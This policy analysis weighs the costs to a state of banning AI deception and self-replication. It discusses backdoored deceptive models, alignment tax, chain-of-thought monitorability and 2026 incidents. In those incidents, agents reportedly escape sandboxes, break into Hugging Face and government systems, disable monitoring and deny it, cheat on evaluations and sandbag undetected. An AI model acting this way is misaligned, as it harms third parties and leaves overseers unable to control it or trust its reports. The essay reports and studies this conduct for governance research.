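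In other experiments by the same group, prompts that resembled the one used in training could trigger the bad behavior. One such prompt told a model that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The models were easy to trigger partly because they had learned from other models' examples. Training on a model's own answers or on written reasoning usually reduced the problem, but neither reliably removed it.

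This leftover misalignment would be most likely to make a military model lie to its own side during deception operations, because the officers running them would talk to it about decoys, cover stories and enemy commanders in much the same terms as its training examples. An office that used the model to plan meals or repair trucks might never see a problem.

Later safety training might not help. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to deceive only when a trigger appeared. The deception survived the standard methods for removing it, and one of those methods made the models better at hiding it. This is encouraging for a state that wants to confine deception to certain situations, since it shows that a model can learn such a condition and keep it. But if the state got the condition wrong, it might not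 be able to correct the model with further training.

A state could avoid relying on one model's character by keeping its deceptive model separate from the models that write reports and run its networks, and by checking what the deceptive model had done from logs of its messages instead of asking it. It could also use simpler programs. *AI Deception* (2025) describes software agents that researchers have trained to hide their goals, for instance by acting in ways that fit several possible aims. A program that steers a vehicle so that observers can't guess its destination has no general character to corrupt and may never need to say anything to its operators. Separation is less convenient and takes some money, but the state would give up much less than if it did without AI in deception altogether.

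### What each wording would cost

The table compares four possible bans.

| What the ban covers | What AI could still do for the state | What the state would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently misleading overseers about the other Beijing red lines | Deceive opponents | Almost nothing, except a way to hide capabilities from inspectors |
| Misleading overseers about anything | Deceive opponents | Also any model too unreliable in its ordinary reports |
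| Any deception that no operator ordered | Deceive opponents on orders | Also whatever a model earns by cheating on its own initiative |
| Any deception by an AI system | Argue, negotiate and advise truthfully | AI's part in ruses, cover identities and covert influence |

The first three estimates assume that a state can train a model to lie to others without the model also lying to the people in charge. If that proved impossible, keeping even the narrowest ban might require a state to stop training AI to deceive its enemies, and much of the difference between the narrow and broad bans would disappear. The state would lose less by stopping, though, because a deception planner that misleads its own commanders is a poor weapon. The evidence so far suggests that the two kinds of lying can be separated, but only imperfectly, and nobody has publicly tested this on a model trained for military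 use.

The estimate for the broadest ban depends on how much a state would gain from deceptive AI. Experiments suggest that deception adds little to persuasion, and the Vending-Bench results leave it unclear how much it helps in bargaining. None of these studies measured military surprise, where the Normandy landings suggest that a single successful deception can be worth many army divisions. A government that expected such opportunities would see a large gain from violating the ban, and it would be unlikely to catch a rival that violated it secretly.

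The broadest ban would also stop useful research unless it made an exception. Betley, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and their colleagues all trained misbehaving models on purpose to learn how the behavior arises and how to detect it. States that gave up such experiments would also find the narrower ban harder to enforce.

Even the narrow bans could require a state to give up much of its secrecy. Dubiński's models looked harmless until the researchers used prompts that resembled their training data. To check whether a military model was honest with its overseers, an inspector would need prompts that resembled that model's training data, which would reveal the state's cover stories and methods of deception. The state could refuse to share them, but then its rival would have to trust that the model was honest without being able to check.

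## What honesty and control cost in performance and time

Both prohibitions would also affect AI systems that never copy themselves or mislead anyone. A state would have to train every powerful system to be honest and stay under control, then test whether the training had worked. The training can make a system worse at other tasks, and the testing delays its deployment.

### How safety training can damage other abilities

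A language model keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights. To change how it behaves, engineers give it examples of good answers or score the answers it produces, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. This process doesn't protect the model's other abilities unless the engineers add a safeguard. A model trained only to refuse dangerous requests may get worse at algebra, because the training changed some weights it also used for algebra. It may also learn unintended habits, such as thinking too briefly about everything because every training example contained one short thought and a refusal.

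Researchers measure how safety training changes a model's performance by giving it the same tests before and after. *SAVeR²* (2026) writes the change as Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J is the model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ is its weights before safety training and θ is its weights afterward. The tax is the size of the drop if Δ is negative, and otherwise there is no tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes there is a loss before anyone measures it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, argues that the evidence doesn't justify that assumption and that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together.

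The formula can also mislead because it attributes the whole change to safety training, though further training on almost anything might have done similar damage. A fairer comparison would also train a copy of the model on the same amount of unrelated material. The choice of tests matters too, since a model that keeps its score in mathematics may have become worse at translation.

According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021. A year later Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model followed instructions much better but did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers greatly reduced these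 losses by mixing in text like that used in GPT-3's original training. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered the test scores of small models but raised those of larger ones.

Growth in model size did not remove the tax for every ability. According to the *Comprehensive Survey*, Lin and colleagues later found that models still lost some skill in translation, reading comprehension and answering questions after training on human feedback. Of the remedies they tried, the best was model merging, which combines the weights from before and after the training, but a slight loss remained.

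### The tax on reasoning

The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and trained two copies of it to refuse harmful requests, each with five passes through 1,000 examples. One copy's examples, which they called DirectRefusal, paired each request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The other's came from an existing collection, SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The table gives the average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

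| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. Its reasoning score fell by about half a point for each one-point reduction in harmful answers, compared with about a quarter of a point with SafeChain.

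The loss varied widely between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a DeepSeek reasoning model lost only one point after training on SafeChain, though it still gave harmful answers 42 percent of the time. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a larger model from the same family had written the SafeChain examples, which therefore resembled its own writing. If they are right, some of the loss comes from training a model to imitate another model's reasoning, and engineers can avoid that part by choosing examples closer to the model's own writing.

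These figures are better evidence of the effects of careless training than of the losses a state would have to accept. The researchers changed all of the model's weights without mixing in anything to preserve its reasoning, a precaution Ouyang's team had taken with GPT-3. Training took 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and 15 with SafeChain, on eight chips. A government that had spent months training a model could take more care.

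Refusing harmful requests is different from being honest with overseers. A model could answer every question about explosives and still report truthfully to its developers, and neither of the Beijing clauses on replication and deception would require it to refuse. Some of the refusals would also be of little interest to a government. Huang and colleagues' example of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word. The untrained model found the right one after a long search through its vocabulary, while the SafeChain copy answered incorrectly.

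### Smaller changes to the model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, repeated the DirectRefusal training on other models with a method that changes much less. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each table of weights, W, as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B is a tall table with r columns, A is a wide one with r rows, and α controls the size of the correction. If W is 4,000 by 4,000 and r is 1, the engineers adjust 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

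In three models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters (weights), LoRA made the model about as safe as full training did and left its reasoning close to the original, and an r of 1 was enough to do this. The largest model got slightly worse at writing code and the middle one at competition mathematics, while the smallest improved. The researchers' explanation is that refusing is a simple behavior that a narrow correction can produce. Full training also makes many changes that refusing doesn't require, and these happen to disturb reasoning.

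Their mathematical model predicts that the damage grows as r rises further above what the new behavior needs, and shrinks as the ability being protected becomes more complex. They checked this on a model whose main skill was following instructions, which they took to be simpler than reasoning, and found that LoRA no longer helped. A state therefore could not assume that LoRA would protect every ability it wanted from a model.

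It is unclear whether honesty is as simple as refusing. When researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activity in a single direction, as described in the previous section, its honesty score rose sharply, but it still gave misaligned answers to about a quarter of questions. It may be that only part of honesty is easy to add without much damage.

A small performance loss from safety training could also be a bad sign. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some safety training changes a model's visible behavior, such as refusing, more easily than it changes how the model reasons. The evidence comes from selected models and is far from conclusive. If the hypothesis is right, the loss is small partly because the training is shallow, and inspectors might reject such training as proof of control. A state would then need deeper training, whose effect on performance these experiments did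 not measure.

Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning by freezing the weights that matter most for it, or by having a reasoning model write the safety examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes starting earlier, by adding synthetic documents about AI to the text a model first learns from. This had a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper counts complexity as part of the tax, along with lost ability, because developers are more likely to adopt a method that fits their existing training.

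### A more direct test of honesty

The experiments in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) are more relevant to the deception clause. The experiments used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, including reward hacking and deception. The paper defines deception much as the MASK benchmark does.

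Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see and build on one another's results. They could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

The best methods reduced the bad behavior for all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on larger models. The agents developed the method for reducing deception on a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and it still worked on one 4.5 times as large. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten problems together in a model with 72 billion parameters.

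The reported methods also largely preserved general capability, because the researchers rejected any that failed tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval on any test fell entirely below the original model's. This allows small losses, since a model could lose almost four points and still pass if both intervals extended two points each way. Chen and colleagues also warn that the methods may have harmed abilities they didn't measure. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

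The capability check is still informative because many ideas failed it. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check and improved the model's behavior. They had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. It appears easier to keep the loss of capability small by trying many methods than by relying on one expert's first idea.

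That kind of search is cheap. At the paper's figure of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips. A government would have to monitor the agents, since 2.4 percent of their attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt.

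They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated audit to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. This suggests that the training itself need not take long, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure.

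A state with careful engineers would therefore probably lose little performance by training its models to be more honest. This estimate is less certain for the most powerful models because most published before-and-after comparisons use much smaller ones. It also depends on the state being able to tell when a model has become honest, and checking that may cost more than the training.

### The price of readable reasoning

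Much of the evidence about a model's honesty comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Monitorability is how well people or other software can detect misbehavior from that reasoning and from the model's actions. The Beijing deception clause doesn't require monitorability, but a state that couldn't read its models' reasoning would find it much harder to show that the models weren't misleading anyone.

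In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) judge how readable a model's reasoning is by its legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and has good coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models of the time did well on both. Emmons and colleagues caution that their method measures how models reason by default, so a high score doesn't rule out that a model could hide its reasoning on purpose.

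*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2025, estimates how much extra computing power it can take to make a model easier to monitor. The paper found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. A developer can therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks longer. The smaller model can do equally well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. OpenAI calls this extra computing power the monitorability tax.

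Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves a problem in 1,000 words and uses 10 units of computing power. A smaller model uses half as much power per word but needs 3,000 words, so it uses 15 units. With the smaller model, a ministry with a fixed number of chips could solve only two-thirds as many problems, though it would solve each one just as well. A state with spare chips could use them to make up the difference.

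When the largest model is already reasoning for as long as is useful, no smaller model can match it, however long the smaller one reasons. A state that needed the best possible answer to a hard problem, such as how to break into a well-defended network, would have to accept either a model that is harder to monitor or a worse answer.

More capable models don't reliably produce more readable reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between capability and readable reasoning in small models, and its direction varied by model and subject. Training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on instruction-following data made its reasoning highly monitorable but its performance substantially worse.

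Developers can also damage readability by accident. If they score a model's written reasoning during training, the model may learn to write what scores well and hide its real reasoning. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that errors in its systems had caused a fraction of its training runs to score written reasoning, a practice it had been trying to avoid. It has since added technical barriers. A state that wanted readable reasoning would have to build similar barriers and give up a source of training data that a less careful rival could use.

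The design of the model may matter more. In an ordinary language model, the text written so far passes through all the layers again before the model writes the next piece, so each step of a long argument produces text. A looped model sends its internal signals through the same group of layers several times without writing anything in between, so people can't read those intermediate steps.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. If those savings held for the most powerful models, a state that refused to use looped designs would need two to ten times as much computing power as a rival to get the same results. That would be a far larger disadvantage than the one in the invented example. However, savings found in research studies often shrink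 in large commercial systems, and OpenAI has promised details of Astra's design only at a later date.

OpenAI uses loops in part of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. They apparently gave up some efficiency to do so, though they did not say how much. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the first reports were true, the company seemed to be breaking "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Other critics worried less about Astra than about rivals who would copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard. With such a standard, a developer that limited loops would no longer lose efficiency relative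 to its competitors.

Kahn notes that obscuring part of a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy, which is another attraction for governments as well as companies. Developers sometimes train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models' reasoning this way. A state that kept its models' reasoning readable would therefore have to guard it more closely.

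### What happened to Astra

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in ordinary text. The model's system card calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

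On most other measures, Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as Sol. OpenAI points out that the worrying results came mainly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors.

These results give a state mixed evidence on whether to accept the deception clause. Astra seems less likely than Sol to mislead its developers, but it could do so more easily. Deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities is close to the behavior the clause forbids.

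OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the decline doesn't prove that capability and monitorability are incompatible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on the design of the model. If he is right, banning loops would not fully restore the monitorability Astra lost. OpenAI has published no estimate of how much performance or time a developer would give up to restore it. A state that insisted on Sol's level of monitorability could use Sol, so it would lose at most whatever Astra can do that Sol can't. That difference may be small for office work, but OpenAI describes Astra as a significant step up in cyberattack skills, which governments value highly.

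Supervising agents also uses computing power, roughly 20 percent as much as the monitored work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training to deal with safety problems, mostly after AI agents got into systems they had no permission to enter. These pauses are the best available evidence of how much time controlling AI can take. Most affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks in simulated environments and receives a score for each attempt.

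| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Progress on Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
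| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| September 20 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

Anthropic discarded three days of training because Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by filling its answers with disclaimers. The company went back to a copy of the model from before it learned these habits and changed the training environments so that it would not learn them again. Honesty training can make a model less useful if the reward is badly designed, but a developer that catches the fault early may lose little time.

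By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its staff could check them. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and returned them to use only after they were repaired. Even a developer that didn't care about safety would have had reason to do some of this work, because a model learns little from a task it can't complete, so a state should attribute only part of such a freeze to control.

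In April Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Anthropic says most teams had, by early summer, met the conditions for returning to their old jobs. If the engineers were away for two to three months, the company gave up between 25 and 38 engineer-years of product work.

OpenAI began its summer pauses after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems. On July 20 it shut down a service that its training depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some work resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls. On August 7 the company slowed work on Astra after concluding that the model might have dangerous hacking skills, and it told the White House that it planned to delay the release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI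 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 it announced the two-week pause and said its largest run was still on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Astra began to reach customers on September 3, so the company had held up its most important model for weeks rather than months.

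The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its own restricted systems. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

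OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the July attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay was surely the more serious loss for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

### Converting delay into capability

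Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, gives a rough estimate of how much capability a developer would lose to a delay. The best score of any model has recently risen by 14 to 16 points a year, so a developer that made no progress for two weeks would lose between 0.5 and 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 156 and their early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, a score of 158, so the loss would be less than a third of the difference between the two models.

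For a state, it is more useful to compare these delays with the lead over competitors. The best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier, or roughly five points on the index. A complete two-week halt would use up about 12 percent of that lead, the 11-day pause 9 percent, and OpenAI's two pauses together about 20 percent.

These figures are upper bounds because neither pause stopped everything. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the summer. OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research". Progress on the index also comes from better data, better methods and early training on text, and much of that work can continue during a pause in reinforcement learning. If only half of a developer's progress depended on the work that stopped, a two-week pause would set it back by at most 0.3 points. Researchers could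 also recover some of the loss later by using the pause to prepare the next run.

The bound applies only to the pause. New security rules can keep slowing research after training resumes, and a significant number of OpenAI's projects were still waiting to move to safer systems when it announced the August measures. The effect of a delay also depends on its timing, which an average rate of progress doesn't show. Two weeks would matter a great deal to a government that expected a rival to beat it to some decisive ability by ten days, but hardly at all to one with a year's lead.

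A developer that stopped completely for two weeks every quarter would lose eight weeks a year, or about 2.3 points, and use up a four-month lead in a little over two years. OpenAI's pauses came closer together, taking up 25 of the 73 days between July 20 and October 1. If they had been complete halts and had continued at that rate, the company would have lost a four-month lead in about a year.

It is hard to predict whether pauses will become more frequent. In a later account of its incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance", and its trouble checking environments in the spring supports this. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that models could do some of the alignment work too. If AI speeds up repairs as much as research, pauses may get shorter even if there are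 more of them.

In an open-ended pause, a leader that stopped completely would lose a four-month lead in four months and be eight months behind after a year, assuming its competitors kept up their pace without it. Some might slow down, because they learn from the leader's published research or train on its models' outputs, but a government could hardly count on that.

In the two-state model, a pause of known length adds a small, fixed amount to G, the gain from violating an agreement. An open-ended pause adds more every month, so a state that began in an assurance game could be in a prisoner's dilemma before the pause ended. A pause that both states observed would not change which of them was ahead, but both would lose ground to countries outside the agreement and wait longer for any benefits from the new models.

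Anthropic's conduct in 2026 reflects this difference. Axios notes that in February the company withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It still stopped some of its training that summer. The company was willing to accept delays it could limit and end itself, but no longer to commit in advance to a pause that might never end. At the end of August, it called for a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

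## Whether controllable systems are more useful to a state

OpenAI and Anthropic paused their training in 2026 without a treaty requiring it, and a government whose agents kept breaking into other people's systems would also have its own reasons to stop. An agent that ignores the limits its operator has set, cheats on its task or misreports its results is worth less to its owner. If that loss is large enough to make G, the gain from violating an agreement, negative, a state would want controllable systems even without a treaty.

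This argument is strongest for faults that show up in daily work. A ministry whose model marks bugs as fixed when they are still there will soon want another model. But the Beijing deception clause does not cover that kind of false report, and a model that broke the clause by hiding its skill at cyberattacks might cause the ministry no trouble for years. Demand for honest work would help a state keep to the red line only if the two kinds of dishonesty tend to occur in the same models. The experiments on reward hacking suggest that they sometimes do.

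### What a cheating model is worth

Cheating makes a model's value hard to measure. METR (2026) found this when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

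| How METR treats attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first figure is roughly what an owner who needs working software gets, and Transformer puts it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An owner who looked only at test scores would expect a system that could handle nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

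The gap between those two figures does not measure the value of control. Honest training would not give Sol a 270-hour horizon, because that figure counts work the model never did. Honest training might still raise the horizon above 11.3 hours, since Sol could probably have done some of the tasks it cheated on. If Sol would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, its horizon might be roughly 71 hours. But leaving out the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

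METR had to rely on other test results, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A defense ministry deciding what to entrust to a model would face the same uncertainty. Some of the cheating might be easy to remove, because METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats.

### The incidents of 2026

A model that cheats outside a test can do its owner far more harm than wasting an attempt. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with their safeguards reduced to show what they were capable of. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers.

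According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the agents had already got a correct answer by cheating, but they kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

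The table lists the main consequences of this attack and two other sets of incidents.

| Incident | For the owner | For others |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems, July | A research model lost, training delayed, one of its own computing clusters taken over, a lawsuit | Agents obtained some private data and login credentials |
| OpenAI's agents enter Australian government systems, including a Medicare portal in June | An apology and a promise to pay for security work | Unauthorized access at four or more public bodies |
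| Anthropic's models breach three organizations during tests | Several weeks' pause in some training | Break-ins at all three |

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the July attack. OpenAI first quarantined the model's weights and has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). After breaking into Hugging Face, the agents returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. In November, Stuart Russell said the company had lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). In its account, OpenAI mentions only the one cluster, does not give its size, and says the incident did not affect customer data or products.

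In the Australian case, OpenAI acknowledged that it should have told officials more, and sooner, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë*. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their AI systems hacking into places they shouldn't have.

An offensive cyber unit might value what OpenAI's agents did in July. They found previously unknown flaws, divided the work among themselves and persisted with problems that no model had solved. A government might pay a great deal for software that did the same to an enemy, but the unit would also want to choose the target and stay hidden. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company OpenAI had no quarrel with, and got in each other's way. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

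### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that owners will make sacrifices for control, because the company turned down a more capable model. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for developers' business, so it presumably gave up some sales.

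OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. It had stopped training its most capable models, and its agents' behavior had publicly embarrassed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. An intelligence service running a model on its own secret network is more like OpenAI's researchers than its customers, so it might well accept a model that OpenAI wouldn't sell.

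Control also made the model less useful. Jain described a "trade off" between staying within scope and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, when a model gives up before a task is done. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but overstepped more, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Stopping to ask at every obstacle wastes the owner's time, but an agent that never asks will eventually do something its owner didn't want. A state that cared only about usefulness would therefore want some control, but perhaps less than a treaty required.

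Safety training can also produce faults. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected that this was caused by training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

It is also unclear whether models become easier to control as they become more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyber scenarios, Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5,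 which had a smaller set of tests, in none. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead anyway.

The two results may be compatible. The institute counted completed attacks, so a more skilled model would look worse than Sol even if it attempted attacks no more often. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, and the institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Still, armed forces would probably run a model without commercial safeguards and give it cyber tasks, so the institute's tests are more relevant to a state than OpenAI's simulation, which used ordinary coding work.

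### Faults that owners never see

An owner can reject a model only for failures it knows about, so competition may favor models that merely seem controllable. Training has the same weakness. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability p, and can always get the answer by cheating. It earns one point for an answer its trainers accept. They catch a cheat with probability d, and then take away f points. Cheating earns more on average than honest work if

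1 − d − df > p

If p is 80 percent and f is 1, the trainers need to catch just over 10 percent of cheats to make honesty the better strategy. If f is still 1 but the model cannot solve the task, so that p is zero, they need to catch more than half. If they only mark cheats as failures, so that f is zero, cheating on an impossible task is the better strategy unless they catch every attempt.

OpenAI's experience fits this. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the July model and found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that training had reinforced it.

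Better detection does not fully solve the problem, because a model can avoid penalties either by behaving well or by hiding what it does. METR found Sol's open misbehavior reassuring, since a developer that noticed it would probably also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults. Monitors flagged Astra less often than Sol, but because Astra is harder to monitor, either better behavior or better concealment could explain the difference. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treats this uncertainty as the central tension in the model. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal monitoring systems and that one had denied doing so.

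OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing in the summer. The agents began leaving notes for one another in May, and an internal team saw some of the notes later that month, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. A security alert exposed the agents on July 19, eight days after they broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials the agents had used, but Hugging Face had already done so.

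By September, OpenAI's new monitoring could flag another agent's escape within 15 minutes. That is a great improvement, even given that one agent is an easier case than hundreds working together. An owner that wants to control its agents can evidently get better at noticing when they are out of its control.

Outsiders can also catch what an owner misses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four research groups examine its models and internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. But Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material, Inc. Russia reports. After the July attack, OpenAI similarly asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to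 examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026), although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the break-in.

An intelligence service would have less help of this kind. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, but a foreign ministry that found a stray AI agent in its network might say nothing and study it. Secret programs also involve few outside experts. A state could therefore benefit from foreign inspection even if it cared only about its own systems, because a rival's inspectors would look hard for faults that the state's own officials might prefer not to find.

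### When speed is worth the failures

An owner that knows about the failures may still accept them. Suppose a closely supervised system finishes 100 tasks in the time a loosely supervised one finishes 130, and the loosely supervised system has a serious failure once in every 1,000 tasks. In that time it completes 30 more tasks and has an average of 0.13 serious failures, so it is the better choice unless the harm from one failure outweighs the value of about 230 tasks. If it fails only once in 10,000 tasks, that threshold rises to about 2,300 tasks.

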